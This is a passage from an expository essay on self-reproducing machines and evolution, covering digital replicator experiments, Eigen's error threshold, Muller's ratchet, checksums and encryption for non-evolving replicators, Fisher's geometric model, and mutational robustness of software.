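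In Tierra the architecture failed differently. Baugh and McMullin (2012), in *The Emergence of Pathological Constructors When Implementing the von Neumann Architecture*, consistently saw mutants that rapidly produced short, broken offspring. These offspring were sterile but took up memory and processor time. When several of these mutants were active at once, their offspring could displace every working program, and the population collapsed.

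Von Neumann's classification does not cover this case. It treats a sterilizing mutation as ending one line without harming the rest. That is true on an unlimited grid, but where machines share a finite space, a faulty constructor can also destroy healthy lines. A more reliable copier would make this rarer, and removing broken offspring quickly might too.

A more favourable result comes from an artificial chemistry, a simulated mixture of molecules that react by rules. In *Semantic closure demonstrated by the evolution of a universal constructor architecture in an artificial chemistry*, Clark, Hickinbotham and Stepney (2017) built the copier and the constructor as string-like molecules that act on a separate description. The description, the copier and the constructor all evolved together and still produced viable offspring, and the meaning of the symbols in the description changed along the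 way. So von Neumann's design does not always collapse into self-copying. But the experiments did not produce the long line of machines with ever more capable D that he hoped for.

### Contact between machines

Testing the claims in von Neumann's own cellular space took much longer because his machine was so large. Salzberg and Sayama (2004), in *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise*, put its size at 50,000 to 200,000 cells. They report that Pesavento had simulated a modified version but lacked the computing power to run even one complete cycle of reproduction.

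Within a few years Golly, a program for running cellular automata, had made such experiments practical. Yinusa and Nehaniv (2011), in *Study of inheritable mutations in von Neumann self-reproducing automata*, used it to change several points on the tape of a self-reproducing machine and follow the effects through later generations. They showed by construction that offspring can inherit the altered traits, including complex ones. This confirms the most important row of von Neumann's classification in the kind of world he designed it for, but a construction doesn't establish how often random changes would produce such inheritance.

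One lineage with an altered tape is still far from an evolving population. Salzberg and Sayama describe von Neumann's machine as too fragile to survive even slight outside disturbance. All its parts, including the control organs, memory and construction arm, are exposed on the grid, so a stray signal from an adjacent machine can rewrite any part it touches. The risk is greatest just after reproduction, when parent and child are close together.

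Von Neumann's rule for spacing out offspring prevents such contact when there are no errors. But the description includes the numbers that set a child's position, so a mutation in them could put the child on top of its parent.

Tierra avoids the problem by protecting its programs. Their processors sit outside the shared memory, and one program can read another's instructions but not overwrite them. Taylor thinks this protection is necessary because each program carries its own copying code, which interference would easily break. He also thinks it rules out much of what makes ecology interesting, such as organisms that use each other as material. His alternative is to have the environment do the copying, so a description only has to cover D. Every description would then be copied equally well, and selection would have to act on what D does, for example on whether it makes its carrier more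 stable.

Small self-reproducing patterns in cellular automata partly achieve this. Langton's loop of 1984 is a square ring of 86 cells with signals running round it. The signals make an arm grow out of the ring and turn three corners until it closes into a second ring with the same signals inside. Much of the copying procedure is built into the rules of the grid. But, as Sayama and Nehaniv objected, the loop cannot pass on any variation, because it copies itself exactly and stops without producing a variant if it runs into its neighbours.

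Hiroki Sayama changed the rules so that broken loops dissolve and free their space, and so that a collision can produce a loop that has different signals but still reproduces. These "evoloops" vary and compete even though nobody programmed mutation or selection into the grid. The rules are deterministic, so the variation is random only in the sense that it arises regardless of whether it is useful.

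Sayama and his colleagues first thought that evoloops varied only in size. Later studies found that the number of possible signal sequences grows combinatorially with the size of the loop, and that different sequences grow in different patterns. Smaller loops reproduce faster and usually take over, so evolution mostly makes the loops simpler. However, Salzberg and Sayama report that complexity increased to a limited extent in hostile environments, and that related worm-shaped replicators, which exchange genes on contact, tended to grow longer.

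Contact breaks von Neumann's machine but produces inherited variation in evoloops. Both run in cellular automata with fixed local rules, so the machine's fragility comes from its particular design rather than from cellular space itself.

### How small a self-reproducer can be

Langton's loop casts doubt on the figure of millions of parts, but small programs that evolve are stronger evidence against it. Von Neumann could have compared the loop to a growing crystal because it cannot inherit a mutation, but that objection doesn't apply to programs that evolve. Researchers keep finding such programs by chance.

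Barricelli, who argued for gradual change at the 1966 symposium, had studied self-replicating patterns in the 1950s. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) recounts that these patterns emerged, without being designed, from populations of simple interacting elements. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that John Koza later found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search and then evolved them further.

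In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015) generated 3 billion random Avida programs of three lengths and found 170 that replicated, or about one in 18 million. Most of the 170 could evolve to reproduce faster, but some could not improve at all. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* reports an exhaustive search, which found that the shortest replicators have eight instructions. Of the roughly 209 billion programs of that length, 914 replicate.

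In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with a "soup" of random 64-byte strings, called tapes, and no fitness goal. The computer repeatedly joined two tapes, ran the result as one program, and separated them again. Because a running program could write on either half, one tape could end up as a copy of the other. Self-replicators arose and took over the soup. The researchers attributed their emergence to interactions between programs, and members of the same group at Google have since tested that explanation.

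Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognizes a single replicator before it spreads. It runs a program through five rounds of copying next to random partners and checks how much of the original survives. They then compared the soup with simple random sampling:

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5 million |
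| Fresh random tapes, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh random tapes, about half of the bytes working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

A byte of 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one tape apart, ready for copying. The last two methods easily outperformed the soup, but someone who understood the language had chosen their odds. When all byte values were equally likely, the soup was about six times faster than chance.

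Knierim and colleagues also tried gradual mutation, changing each byte with a small probability and testing again. This was slower than drawing fresh tapes. When one byte in 100 changed per round, with all values equally likely, the first replicator took 440 million tests. Small steps have no advantage before the first replicator exists because selection has nothing to multiply and so cannot preserve partial progress. Most tests go to programs that barely differ from ones that have already failed. But random sampling can never fill the soup with replicators. A replicator needs interaction to spread, and only then can small inherited changes begin to help.

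In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after replicators appear. They started with about 524,000 random 32-byte programs, written in the machine code of the Z80 microprocessor. Each program was in one of 32 niches, each with its own polynomial. A program that computed the polynomial correctly was more likely to interact with others, but it spread only if it also copied itself.

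The first replicators to take over filled all 32 bytes with pairs of instructions that copied two bytes at a time. They had no room for anything else, and the population could solve fewer polynomials as they spread. A second type later replaced them. It used a few bytes to set up a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so its copier (von Neumann's B) was shorter and left room on the tape for other functions (his D). Programs then evolved that could both reproduce and solve their polynomial, including some quadratics and cubics.

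The shorter block copier won partly because it tolerated mutations better. When Cicala and colleagues changed one, four or eight bytes in 100 replicators of each type, the block copiers still copied correctly significantly more often than the other type. They also took over when solving polynomials brought no reward, though more slowly. When the researchers removed the block-copying instruction and similar instructions from the language, a third type with an explicit loop evolved and took over. Without the polynomials, that takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

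These runs are stronger evidence against von Neumann's classification than the changed decoding tables are. In the Z80 soup, mutation and selection improved the copying machinery itself.

What about the critical size? The examples differ enormously in scale, and also in how much help the machine gets from its world:

| World | Self-reproducer | Size | What the world supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's cellular space | Universal constructor with a tape | 50,000 to 200,000 cells | Local rules for single cells |
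| Langton's cellular space | Loop | 86 cells | Rules that move the signals and shape the arm |
| Avida | Hasegawa's machine with a description | 644 words | A processor, and instructions for copying a word and releasing a child |
| Avida | Shortest self-copier | 8 instructions | The same |
| Z80 soup | Block copier | A few bytes on a 32-byte tape | A processor, an instruction that copies a block, and a partner's tape to write on |

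A machine does not always have to be very large to make its equal. In Avida, eight instructions are enough. But the small replicators are small because copying is a basic operation in their worlds and their raw material is free memory. The machine in von Neumann's lecture had to identify and assemble drifting parts. None of these experiments measured how many parts that would take, and his guess of millions may be reasonable.

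He also proposed that machines above the critical size could build ever more capable successors. The soups can't test this because their tapes have a fixed length. A 32-byte program has room for a better copier and a cubic polynomial, but eventually it has no space for further additions. Avida programs can grow longer, and so can the tape of von Neumann's machine. A longer description has more room for improvements, but it is also more likely to be copied with errors.

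## How many copying errors a line of machines can survive

If a machine's description has a million symbols and its copier gets one symbol in a million wrong, the copier makes one mistake per copy on average, and only about 37 percent of the offspring get a perfect description. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out when selection can make up for errors like these. He was interested in the origin of life, but his calculation applies to anything that reproduces by copying a string of symbols.

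### Eigen's error threshold

Suppose that some machines in a population have the best description, which is *L* symbols long, and the rest have damaged versions of it. The best machines leave σ times as many offspring as the damaged ones. The copier gets each symbol wrong with probability *u*, so a whole copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup>. For every offspring that a damaged machine leaves, a best machine leaves σ(1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup> perfect ones. If that number is below 1, the best machines become rarer until they disappear. The best description therefore persists only if

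σ(1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup> > 1, or roughly *L* < ln σ / *u*.

The error rate at which this condition fails is the *error threshold*. With *L* = 1,000,000 and σ = 2, *u* must stay below 0.69 / 1,000,000, or about 7 errors in 10 million symbols. The same reasoning gives the share of best machines in the long run, which is (σ(1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup> − 1) / (σ − 1):

| Errors per 10 million symbols | Perfect copies | Long-run share of best machines |
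|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 74% | 48% |
| 5 | 61% | 21% |
| 10 | 37% | 0 |

The population in the last row can survive, because damaged machines can still reproduce. But selection no longer preserves the description, so errors accumulate until the description is practically random text.

Increasing the advantage σ helps little, because the maximum length of the description grows only in proportion to the logarithm of σ. At the same error rate, doubling the length requires σ to rise from 2 to 4, and making it ten times as long requires σ = 1,024. A copier that makes a tenth as many errors also allows a description ten times as long, with σ still at 2.

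The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every symbol, that a second error never repairs the first, and that the population is unlimited. Ignoring repairs seems to be safe. In *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*, Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) solved Eigen's full model numerically for 100 binary symbols and a best version that reproduces ten times as fast as the others. The formula gives a threshold of 2.27 percent, very close to the error rate at which the best version disappeared in the full solution.

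The assumption that all damaged versions are equally bad is more doubtful. Bratus and colleagues warn that the formula holds only in that case, and that it is dangerous to conclude in general that the maximum length is inversely proportional to the error rate. Some other fitness rules produce no threshold. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* describes one where fitness declines gradually as the error rate rises.

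Because some changes are neutral, *L* should count only the symbols where an error does harm. Musso and Feverati (2011) tested this version of the formula in *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*. They evolved populations of 300 Turing machines to write the binary digits of π. A Turing machine is a simple device that reads and writes a tape according to a table of instructions. The tables could grow by adding spare instructions, which did nothing until a mutation brought them into use. Machines competed in pairs, and the winner left two copies and the loser none, which makes σ about 2 for a rare best machine. Each instruction had three entries that could mutate, so at a mutation rate *p* the formula allows about 0.69 / 3*p* working instructions. Over time the populations moved toward this limit, and the evolved machines seldom exceeded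 it, though they could carry any number of spare instructions.

Sterile mutants need a separate calculation because they leave no descendants to compete with the best machines. σ then means little, but each best machine must still leave more than one good copy on average. The original version of von Neumann's machine fails this test at any error rate above zero, because it has only one fertile descendant at a time. With a million-symbol description, one error per 10 million symbols and every error fatal, its line would last about ten generations. If each machine instead has two descendants, each fertile unless it contains an error, the line can survive as long as 2(1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup> > 1, which again allows about 7 errors per 10 million symbols.

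### Muller's ratchet

A small population can decay even when its copying error rate is well within Eigen's limit. The geneticist H. J. Muller called the cause "an irreversible ratchet mechanism" in a 1964 paper quoted in *Muller's ratchet in a near-critical regime* (2023). Suppose that only a few machines still have a perfect description. By chance, they may all fail to leave a perfect copy in the same generation. The best machines left then have one error each, and if errors never reverse, the population can never regain a perfect description. Later, the machines with one error may disappear in the same way.

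The ratchet clicks when the group of machines with the fewest errors dies out, and how often this happens depends mostly on the size of that group. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, start from a model by John Haigh in which each copy picks up λ new harmful errors on average, and each error multiplies fitness by 1 − *s*. In a population of *N* machines, the best group then has about *N*e<sup>−λ/*s*</sup> members. Their rule of thumb is that clicks are exponentially rare if γ = λ / (*s* ln(*N*λ)) is below 1/2 and very frequent if it is above 1.

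For a million-symbol description and one error per 10 million symbols, λ is 0.1 if every error does some harm. The rule then gives:

| Machines | Fitness lost per error | Size of best group | γ | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 368 | 0.22 | Exponentially rare |
| 1,000 | 2% | 7 | 1.09 | Very frequent |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 6,700 | 0.43 | Exponentially rare |

The milder errors are more dangerous to the population of 1,000. Selection quickly removes badly damaged machines, but slightly damaged ones accumulate until hardly any perfect machines remain.

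*Muller's ratchet clicks in finite time* (2013) proves that if all mutations are harmful, the ratchet keeps clicking forever in a population of any finite size. In a large population, though, the wait for a click may be longer than the population will exist. The proof also leaves out repairs and improvements. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* points out that a description with more errors has more places where a random change can correct one, which can stop the ratchet. In a small population, however, damage can reduce the number of surviving offspring, which shrinks the population and speeds up the ratchet.

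Sexual reproduction also works against the ratchet, because two parents with errors in different places can have a child with fewer errors than either. Engineers have simpler remedies, such as restoring the description from an archive or comparing several copies and keeping what most of them share.

### Making copies more reliable

Eigen noticed that a line of machines can have difficulty evolving its own error correction. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) estimates that without proofreading, chemical copying makes one error per 100 to 1,000 symbols, which limits descriptions to a few hundred or a thousand symbols. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that a description this short may have no room for the instructions to build an error corrector, and that it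 can't get longer without one. A designer can avoid the problem by building the corrector into the first machine.

Von Neumann thought about errors mainly in computing, where the same arithmetic applies. In his fourth Illinois lecture, he calculated how reliable parts would need to be if any failure were fatal. A brain has 10<sup>10</sup> neurons that each fire about ten times a second, or 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations over 60 years, so the chance of error per operation could be no more than 0.5 × 10<sup>−20</sup>. A computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, would need an error rate of 10<sup>−13</sup> per operation to run for seven hours. Vacuum tubes were not that reliable, and von Neumann doubted that neurons were.

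Von Neumann concluded that organisms must be able to "operate across errors". An organism ignores a fault that doesn't matter, and it bypasses a serious one and repairs it later if it can. Engineers of the time had their computers stop at the first error, because they could find a single fault by repeatedly dividing the machine in two, but this method breaks down when there are many faults. Von Neumann guessed that an organism that stopped at the first error would not last a millisecond. But he also saw that parts independent enough to take over in an emergency may end up working against each other.

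Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, showed how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. The simplest method is to run three copies of a machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies fail or all three do:

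3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε = 0.01, the vote is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. A faultless voter reduces the error whenever ε is below 1/2, but real voters are made of unreliable parts too. If the voter errs with probability *v*, the error after voting is *v* + (1 − 2*v*)(3ε² − 2ε³). When *v* is 1/6 or more, repeated voting increases the error until the result is no better than a coin toss. When *v* is below 1/6, the error settles at a stable level. For example, a voter that errs 8 percent of the time leaves a final error of about 10 percent.

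Von Neumann's method for protecting any network of parts works only if each part fails less than 0.73 percent of the time. It also roughly triples the number of parts with every step of the calculation, so a calculation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10<sup>76</sup> times as many parts. His alternative, multiplexing, sends each signal along a bundle of lines and regularly pulls the bundle back toward the value most of its lines carry. With parts that fail 0.5 percent of the time, he estimated that a computer of 2,500 tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors.

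Protecting a description takes far fewer resources than protecting a calculation. Suppose that a machine carries its description on three identical tapes, copies each with one error per 10,000 symbols, and takes a majority vote on every symbol before using the description. If the voting is free of errors, the error rate falls to about 3 in 100 million symbols. With σ = 2, a million-symbol description is far beyond Eigen's threshold on a single tape but comfortably within it on three.

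The machine has to take this vote in every generation. If it stored three tapes and compared them only much later, the vote would fail because all three would have decayed. A binary symbol that changes with probability ε in each generation is right after *n* generations with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that probability falls to 57 percent after 10,000 generations. Gács (1986), who continued von Neumann's work on reliable computation, holds that stored information must be "actively maintained".

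Checksums require even fewer resources. A checksum is a short number computed from the description, and a machine can recompute it from each new copy and check that the two numbers match. A *k*-bit checksum has 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible values, so a randomly corrupted copy has about a 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup> chance of matching by accident. For 64 bits, that is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

A checksum only detects errors, so the machine has to throw away bad copies and try again. If the description has a million symbols and the machine miscopies one in 100,000, it would need about 22,000 attempts to get one perfect copy. It can avoid this by dividing the description into blocks of 1,000 symbols, each with its own checksum. About 99 percent of blocks come out right the first time, and the machine recopies only the others. With 64-bit checksums, an error would go undetected about once in 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>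 copies of the whole description.

### Replicators designed not to evolve

If errors can be this rare, a designer could build self-reproducing machines that almost never mutate. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues that such machines would hardly evolve, even if they competed for limited resources. He was answering a claim that selection is as inescapable as gravity wherever actors compete and pass on their characteristics.

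His argument uses Price's equation, which in its simplest form sets the change in the average of a heritable characteristic equal to that characteristic's covariance with relative fitness. If all the machines are nearly identical, there is almost no variation for fitness to covary with, so the average barely changes, however strong the competition. Complex adaptations need many rounds of selection, with accurate inheritance and a large part of the population dying and being replaced each time. Replicators that only fill the available space may not go through many generations, since a hundred doublings would turn one machine into about 10<sup>30</sup>.

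Yudkowsky endorses a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to prevent variation by encrypting the machine's instructions so that changing one bit scrambles the whole decrypted text. A mutant would then get gibberish instead of a slightly different design. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why not just use a checksum, and another replied that a machine with a broken checker might still work, while a machine with a broken decryption routine could not read its instructions.

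Suppose every machine checks its description before reproducing, and one machine's checker jams and approves everything. That machine may pass on a damaged description, but its child normally has a working checker, which rejects the description, and the line ends. The fault becomes heritable only if the damage happens to disable the child's checker and leaves the rest of the child working.

Suppose, using invented rates, that one checker in a million jams and one unchecked copy in 10,000 has damage that stops its descendants from checking. Then one birth in 10<sup>10</sup> starts a line without checks. Such births would be far more common than errors that slip past a 64-bit checksum, so the checker is the weak point and a longer checksum would be useless. Von Neumann made the same point about single-line networks, which can't be more reliable than their last component. A million births would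 almost certainly be safe, but a hundred billion would produce about ten lines that mutate freely and save the time that checking takes.

One such line may be enough to cause trouble. Another commenter imagined replicators that multiply until a separate circuit stops them. A single mutation that disables the circuit would start unlimited growth, without a long series of improvements.

Encryption blocks the easiest escape, but there may be others. The self-copier that arose in Hasegawa's Avida experiments had stopped decoding its description and copied its working half directly. An encrypted machine that did the same would no longer need its encrypted description. This should be easier to prevent in physical machines than in programs, because programs can read their own memory.

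None of these safeguards stops deliberate changes. Anyone who can edit the description and compute a new checksum can produce a variant that passes every check, and so can the machine itself if it includes a device like the one von Neumann suggested for rewriting its description. One commenter noted that encrypted computer viruses are often designed to mutate after decryption. Digital signatures would stop people who don't have the key, but not the key's owner or someone who builds a similar machine without the check. So the argument for replicators that can't evolve is convincing for accidental errors in the description, provided the number of births is not enormous.

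### Damage that bypasses the description

A machine can also inherit a fault that is not in its description. Yudkowsky gives the example of a robot arm that fails to place one atom when it builds the next machine's arm, which then makes the same omission. He compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Von Neumann's classification does not cover damage that a constructor builds into its offspring. Yudkowsky doubts that these faults would lead to much evolution. A missing atom might cut reproduction time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, an advantage of one part in 100 million.

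Copying errors could cause a line of machines to decay. Kowald (2015) uses this idea in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?* to explain why nobody has found alien machines in the solar system. Space probes that land on an asteroid, build copies of themselves and send them to other stars could cross the galaxy in a few million years. But each probe builds its successor with slightly inaccurate tools, and the successor's tools are even less accurate, even if the stored plans stay perfect.

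In Kowald's model of self-reproducing probes, each generation works 95 percent as well as the one before, so after *n* generations the quality is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. Probes take longer to reproduce as their quality falls, and below 10 percent they can't reproduce at all, so the line ends after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart, the probes get no farther than 225 light years from their starting point. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100.

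The collapse depends heavily on how much of the damage each generation passes on. Let *d* be the quality a probe has lost, as a fraction of the original. Suppose that its offspring inherits a share *r* of that loss and adds a new loss *e*, so that

*d*<sub>next</sub> = *r* × *d* + *e*.

If *r* is less than 1, the loss levels off at *e* / (1 − *r*). In Kowald's model, *r* is 0.95 and *e* is 0.05, so the loss approaches 100 percent. If *r* is 0.94, the loss levels off at 83 percent, and the probes keep reproducing forever, though very slowly. If *r* is 0.5, perhaps because each probe calibrates its tools against a physical standard, the loss levels off at 10 percent and the probes hardly slow down.

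Kowald accepts that such a probe is possible, and says that living cells avoid runaway errors in much the same way, but he argues that nobody would want to build one. Higher accuracy takes more equipment and time, and he expects designers who live for a few thousand years at most to prefer faster probes that reach the nearest stars. This may be true of most civilizations, but one more patient civilization would be enough to fill the galaxy. The model also has no selection, because it treats all the probes in a generation as equally good, whereas real ones would vary. If a probe built ten successors and two were as good as itself, the undamaged line would grow even if the average successor was worse.

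### Choosing an error rate

A machine that copies itself perfectly and can't rewrite its description can neither decay nor improve. Designers should keep the error rate as low as practical in machines meant to do a known job reliably. Machines meant to find better ways of doing the job through mutation need some errors, but not so many that they lose their improvements.

Musso and Feverati evolved Turing machines at 11 mutation rates, from about 0.5 to 74 changes per 10,000 entries, and a rate of 3.6 gave the best results. At lower rates selection had too little variation to work with, and at higher rates the machines could not keep enough working instructions. The best rate also depended on how long the experiment ran. Musso and Feverati suggest starting with a high rate and reducing it as the programs grow. This follows from Eigen's formula, because a description that doubles in length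 can tolerate only about half as many errors per symbol.

A rough calculation shows that the best error rate for finding improvements can be too high for keeping them. If a copy has *m* errors on average and very few possible errors are useful, the chance that it has one useful error and no others is proportional to *m*e<sup>−*m*</sup>. This chance is highest at one error per copy, but with σ = 2 the line can't survive more than 0.69 errors per copy, assuming that nearly all errors are harmful.

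The error rate doesn't have to be the same everywhere. A designer could check the parts of the description that cover A, B, C and the checker itself, and leave the part that covers D unchecked. Copying errors would then no longer sterilize the offspring by damaging the plans for the constructor, and D could still vary. But the copying machinery could no longer improve by mutation, as it did in the Z80 soup when the shorter block copier took over.

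## Why most random changes do harm

Even at the best possible error rate, a machine's descendants improve only if some of the errors help. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher devised a simple model of how often random changes help.

### Fisher's geometric model

Suppose *n* numbers, such as the length of an arm and the power of its motor, describe a machine's design. The design is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and the best design for the circumstances is another point at distance *z* from it. A mutation moves the design a distance *r* in a random direction, and it helps if it brings the design closer to the best point.

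Let *c* be how far the mutation moves the design straight toward the best point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance afterwards is *z*² − 2*zc* + *r*², so the mutation helps only if *c* is greater than *r*²/2*z*. It has to make that much progress just to compensate for its sideways movement. A random step spreads over all *n* traits, so when *n* is large, *c* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *r*/√*n*. Therefore

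P(mutation helps) ≈ 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below *x*. For a design with 100 traits at distance 1 from the best one:

| Step size *r* | *r*√*n* / 2*z* | Chance of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.1% |

Small changes help more often than large ones, but even the smallest do harm slightly more than half the time. A change is also less likely to help as a machine becomes more complex or gets closer to its best form. A step of 0.02 would help only 16 percent of the time if the design had 10,000 traits, or if it had 100 traits but was already within 0.1 of the best point. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2016) gives a rule of thumb that when the number of traits, *n*, is large, a mutation has an appreciable chance of helping only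 if its size is less than 1/√*n* of the remaining distance to the best point, which is a tenth of that distance for 100 traits.

Most random changes do harm because of their side effects. In complex organisms, a mutation that improves the trait under selection also slightly changes many other traits, according to *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014).

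It doesn't follow that the smallest changes contribute most to improvement. The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that a new variant with a very small advantage will probably die out by chance before it can spread. In a large population, its chance of spreading is roughly proportional to its advantage. In the example, steps of 0.2 help only a third as often as steps of 0.02, but they produce about 2.4 times as many lasting improvements, and the best size is about 0.12. (These figures assume that the advantage is proportional to the drop in squared distance. This is approximately true for small steps on the bell-shaped fitness peak that *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* uses to describe Fisher's model.)

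As *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* explains, mutations in Fisher's model act directly on the traits, whereas a mutation in von Neumann's scheme changes a symbol in the description on the tape. *Monotonicity of fitness landscapes and mutation rate control* adapts Fisher's geometry to strings of symbols by defining distance as the number of places where two strings differ, so the smallest possible step is one symbol. If a description of 1,000 binary symbols differs from the best one in 20 places, a random change of one symbol helps 2 percent of the time. With 28 possible symbols instead of two, the change must also produce the right one of 27 alternatives, and the chance falls to 0.07 percent.

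Even this version assumes that every correction helps a little, whatever the rest of the string contains. But in a program, one wrong symbol can make all the others useless.

### The objection from formal languages

Murray Eden, an electrical engineer at MIT, made this objection at the 1966 symposium whose proceedings Moorhead and Kaplan edited. He said that no existing formal language can tolerate random changes to its sentences: "Meaning is almost invariably destroyed." He also compared the number of possible proteins with the number that nature could have tried. A chain of 250 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, has about 10<sup>325</sup> possible sequences. By Eden's generous estimate, only about 10<sup>52</sup> protein molecules have ever existed. He argued that either useful proteins are very common among the possible ones, or some regularity leads from one useful protein to the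 next. He thought the evidence suggested that they were not common, and wanted biologists to look for the regularity.

Schützenberger's version of the objection was more general. Mutation changes the text that specifies an organism or machine, while selection acts on what the organism or machine does, and similar texts need not produce similar behaviour. In his example of a botany textbook, turning one or two words per page into gibberish changes far fewer letters than replacing every common name with the Latin one, but only the gibberish damages the meaning. Selection can improve behaviour gradually only if small changes in the text tend to make small changes in behaviour, which Fisher's model assumes.

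The biologists replied with examples. Richard Lewontin said that replacing a single amino acid often leaves an enzyme working but changes the acidity at which it works best. Alex Fraser had simulated populations with simple genes instead of program text, and they reached suitable answers surprisingly fast. Schützenberger did not dispute that such changes work in living things. He wanted a general principle that would explain why they work and that someone could use to build a computer program with the same property. He called Waddington's suggestion of meaningful blocks a postulate, because nobody had explained where the blocks came from. Richard Levins suggested that evolution itself had produced the match between text and behaviour. Schützenberger thought this made the problem worse, since random changes would then have to produce the match as well.

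### Friedberg's learning machine

Eden also said that every attempt to make computers learn by random variation and selection had been "spectacularly unsuccessful", though he acknowledged the programmers might have set up the problem badly. Richard Friedberg had made one of the best-known attempts. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1958 that he had used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer called Herman, with a "teacher" and a "learner".

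*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) describes a machine that wrote random programs of 64 instructions for very simple tasks, such as computing the logical AND of two bits. If a program succeeded, its instructions became more likely to appear in the same positions in later programs. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have.

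The learning machine did worse than chance because it changed one instruction at a time and the test gave no marks for being nearly right. It therefore spent most of its time on programs that were nearly the same as ones that had already failed, as did the gradual mutation that Knierim and colleagues tried. Most small changes to such a program make either no difference or a drastic one, which Minsky called the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. Small steps help on Fisher's smooth hill, but on flat ground they only slow the search.

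Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, improved the method and compared it with runs that did not score individual instructions. They concluded that scoring can help. By Minsky's account, the improved machine still did a little worse than chance, even when it started with some useful instructions. He thought the improvements worked only by making the search take larger steps, and so behave more like chance. He blamed the scoring of single instructions, because instructions work in groups and one that is useful in one program may be worthless in the next. Both conclusions could be true, since the machine might have done even worse without scoring.

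Dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order worked much better. If each of two parts takes 100,000 random attempts to solve, solving both at once takes about 10 billion, while solving one and then the other takes 200,000. But this success didn't depend on the learning mechanism, and someone had to know how to divide the problem.

Friedberg's machine started from random programs, so its failure shows how hard it is to find a working program by this method. The failure is much weaker evidence of how random changes affect a program that already works.

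### How much of a working program can change

The sorting programs described earlier were the simplest of 22 that Schulte and colleagues mutated. The others included 14 production programs, such as the compression tool bzip2 and the web server lighttpd. The researchers mutated only code that the tests ran, because changes elsewhere would pass automatically. On average, 36.8 percent of the variants passed every test.

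| Programs | Share of statements the tests ran | Variants that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sorting programs | 100% | 26.7% |
| 4 benchmark programs with very thorough tests | 82–96% | 29.8% |
| 14 production programs | 38% on average | 43.7% |

Weak tests probably account for part of the difference between the groups. When a bubble sort only had to compile and run without crashing, 84.8 percent of variants passed. Of the machine-level variants of the audio encoder oggenc, 22 percent passed one set of tests and 72 percent passed another. These results make it hard to treat 36.8 percent as a constant, although Schulte and colleagues call robustness "an inherent property of software". They admit that a competent programmer could choose kinds of mutation that would give almost any figure.

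More than a fifth of variants passed even when a program had thousands of tests. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reached the same general conclusion using a different tool and programming language. It seems reasonable to estimate that a fifth to a third of changes to whole statements are neutral.

Most of these variants probably run differently from the original program. In mutation testing, programmers plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them, and some of the altered programs are exactly equivalent to the original. Schulte and colleagues found four studies that put this share at 6 to 10 percent, though those studies used other kinds of mutation. Many neutral variants do the same job in a slightly different way. For example, quicksort splits a list in two and sorts each part, and a variant that sorts the parts in the opposite order gives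 the same result.

Other changes produce a wrong value that never reaches the output. If a program calculates a temperature only to check whether it is above 100, a mutation that turns 37 into 41 makes no difference. If an error has to pass through 30 such steps, and each has a 10 percent chance of removing it, only about 4 percent of errors get through. The computer scientist William Langdon and his colleagues call this "failed disruption propagation" and have found that the effects of changes deep inside nested code are especially likely to disappear this way. But a change that can't affect the output can improve the program only by making it faster or smaller.

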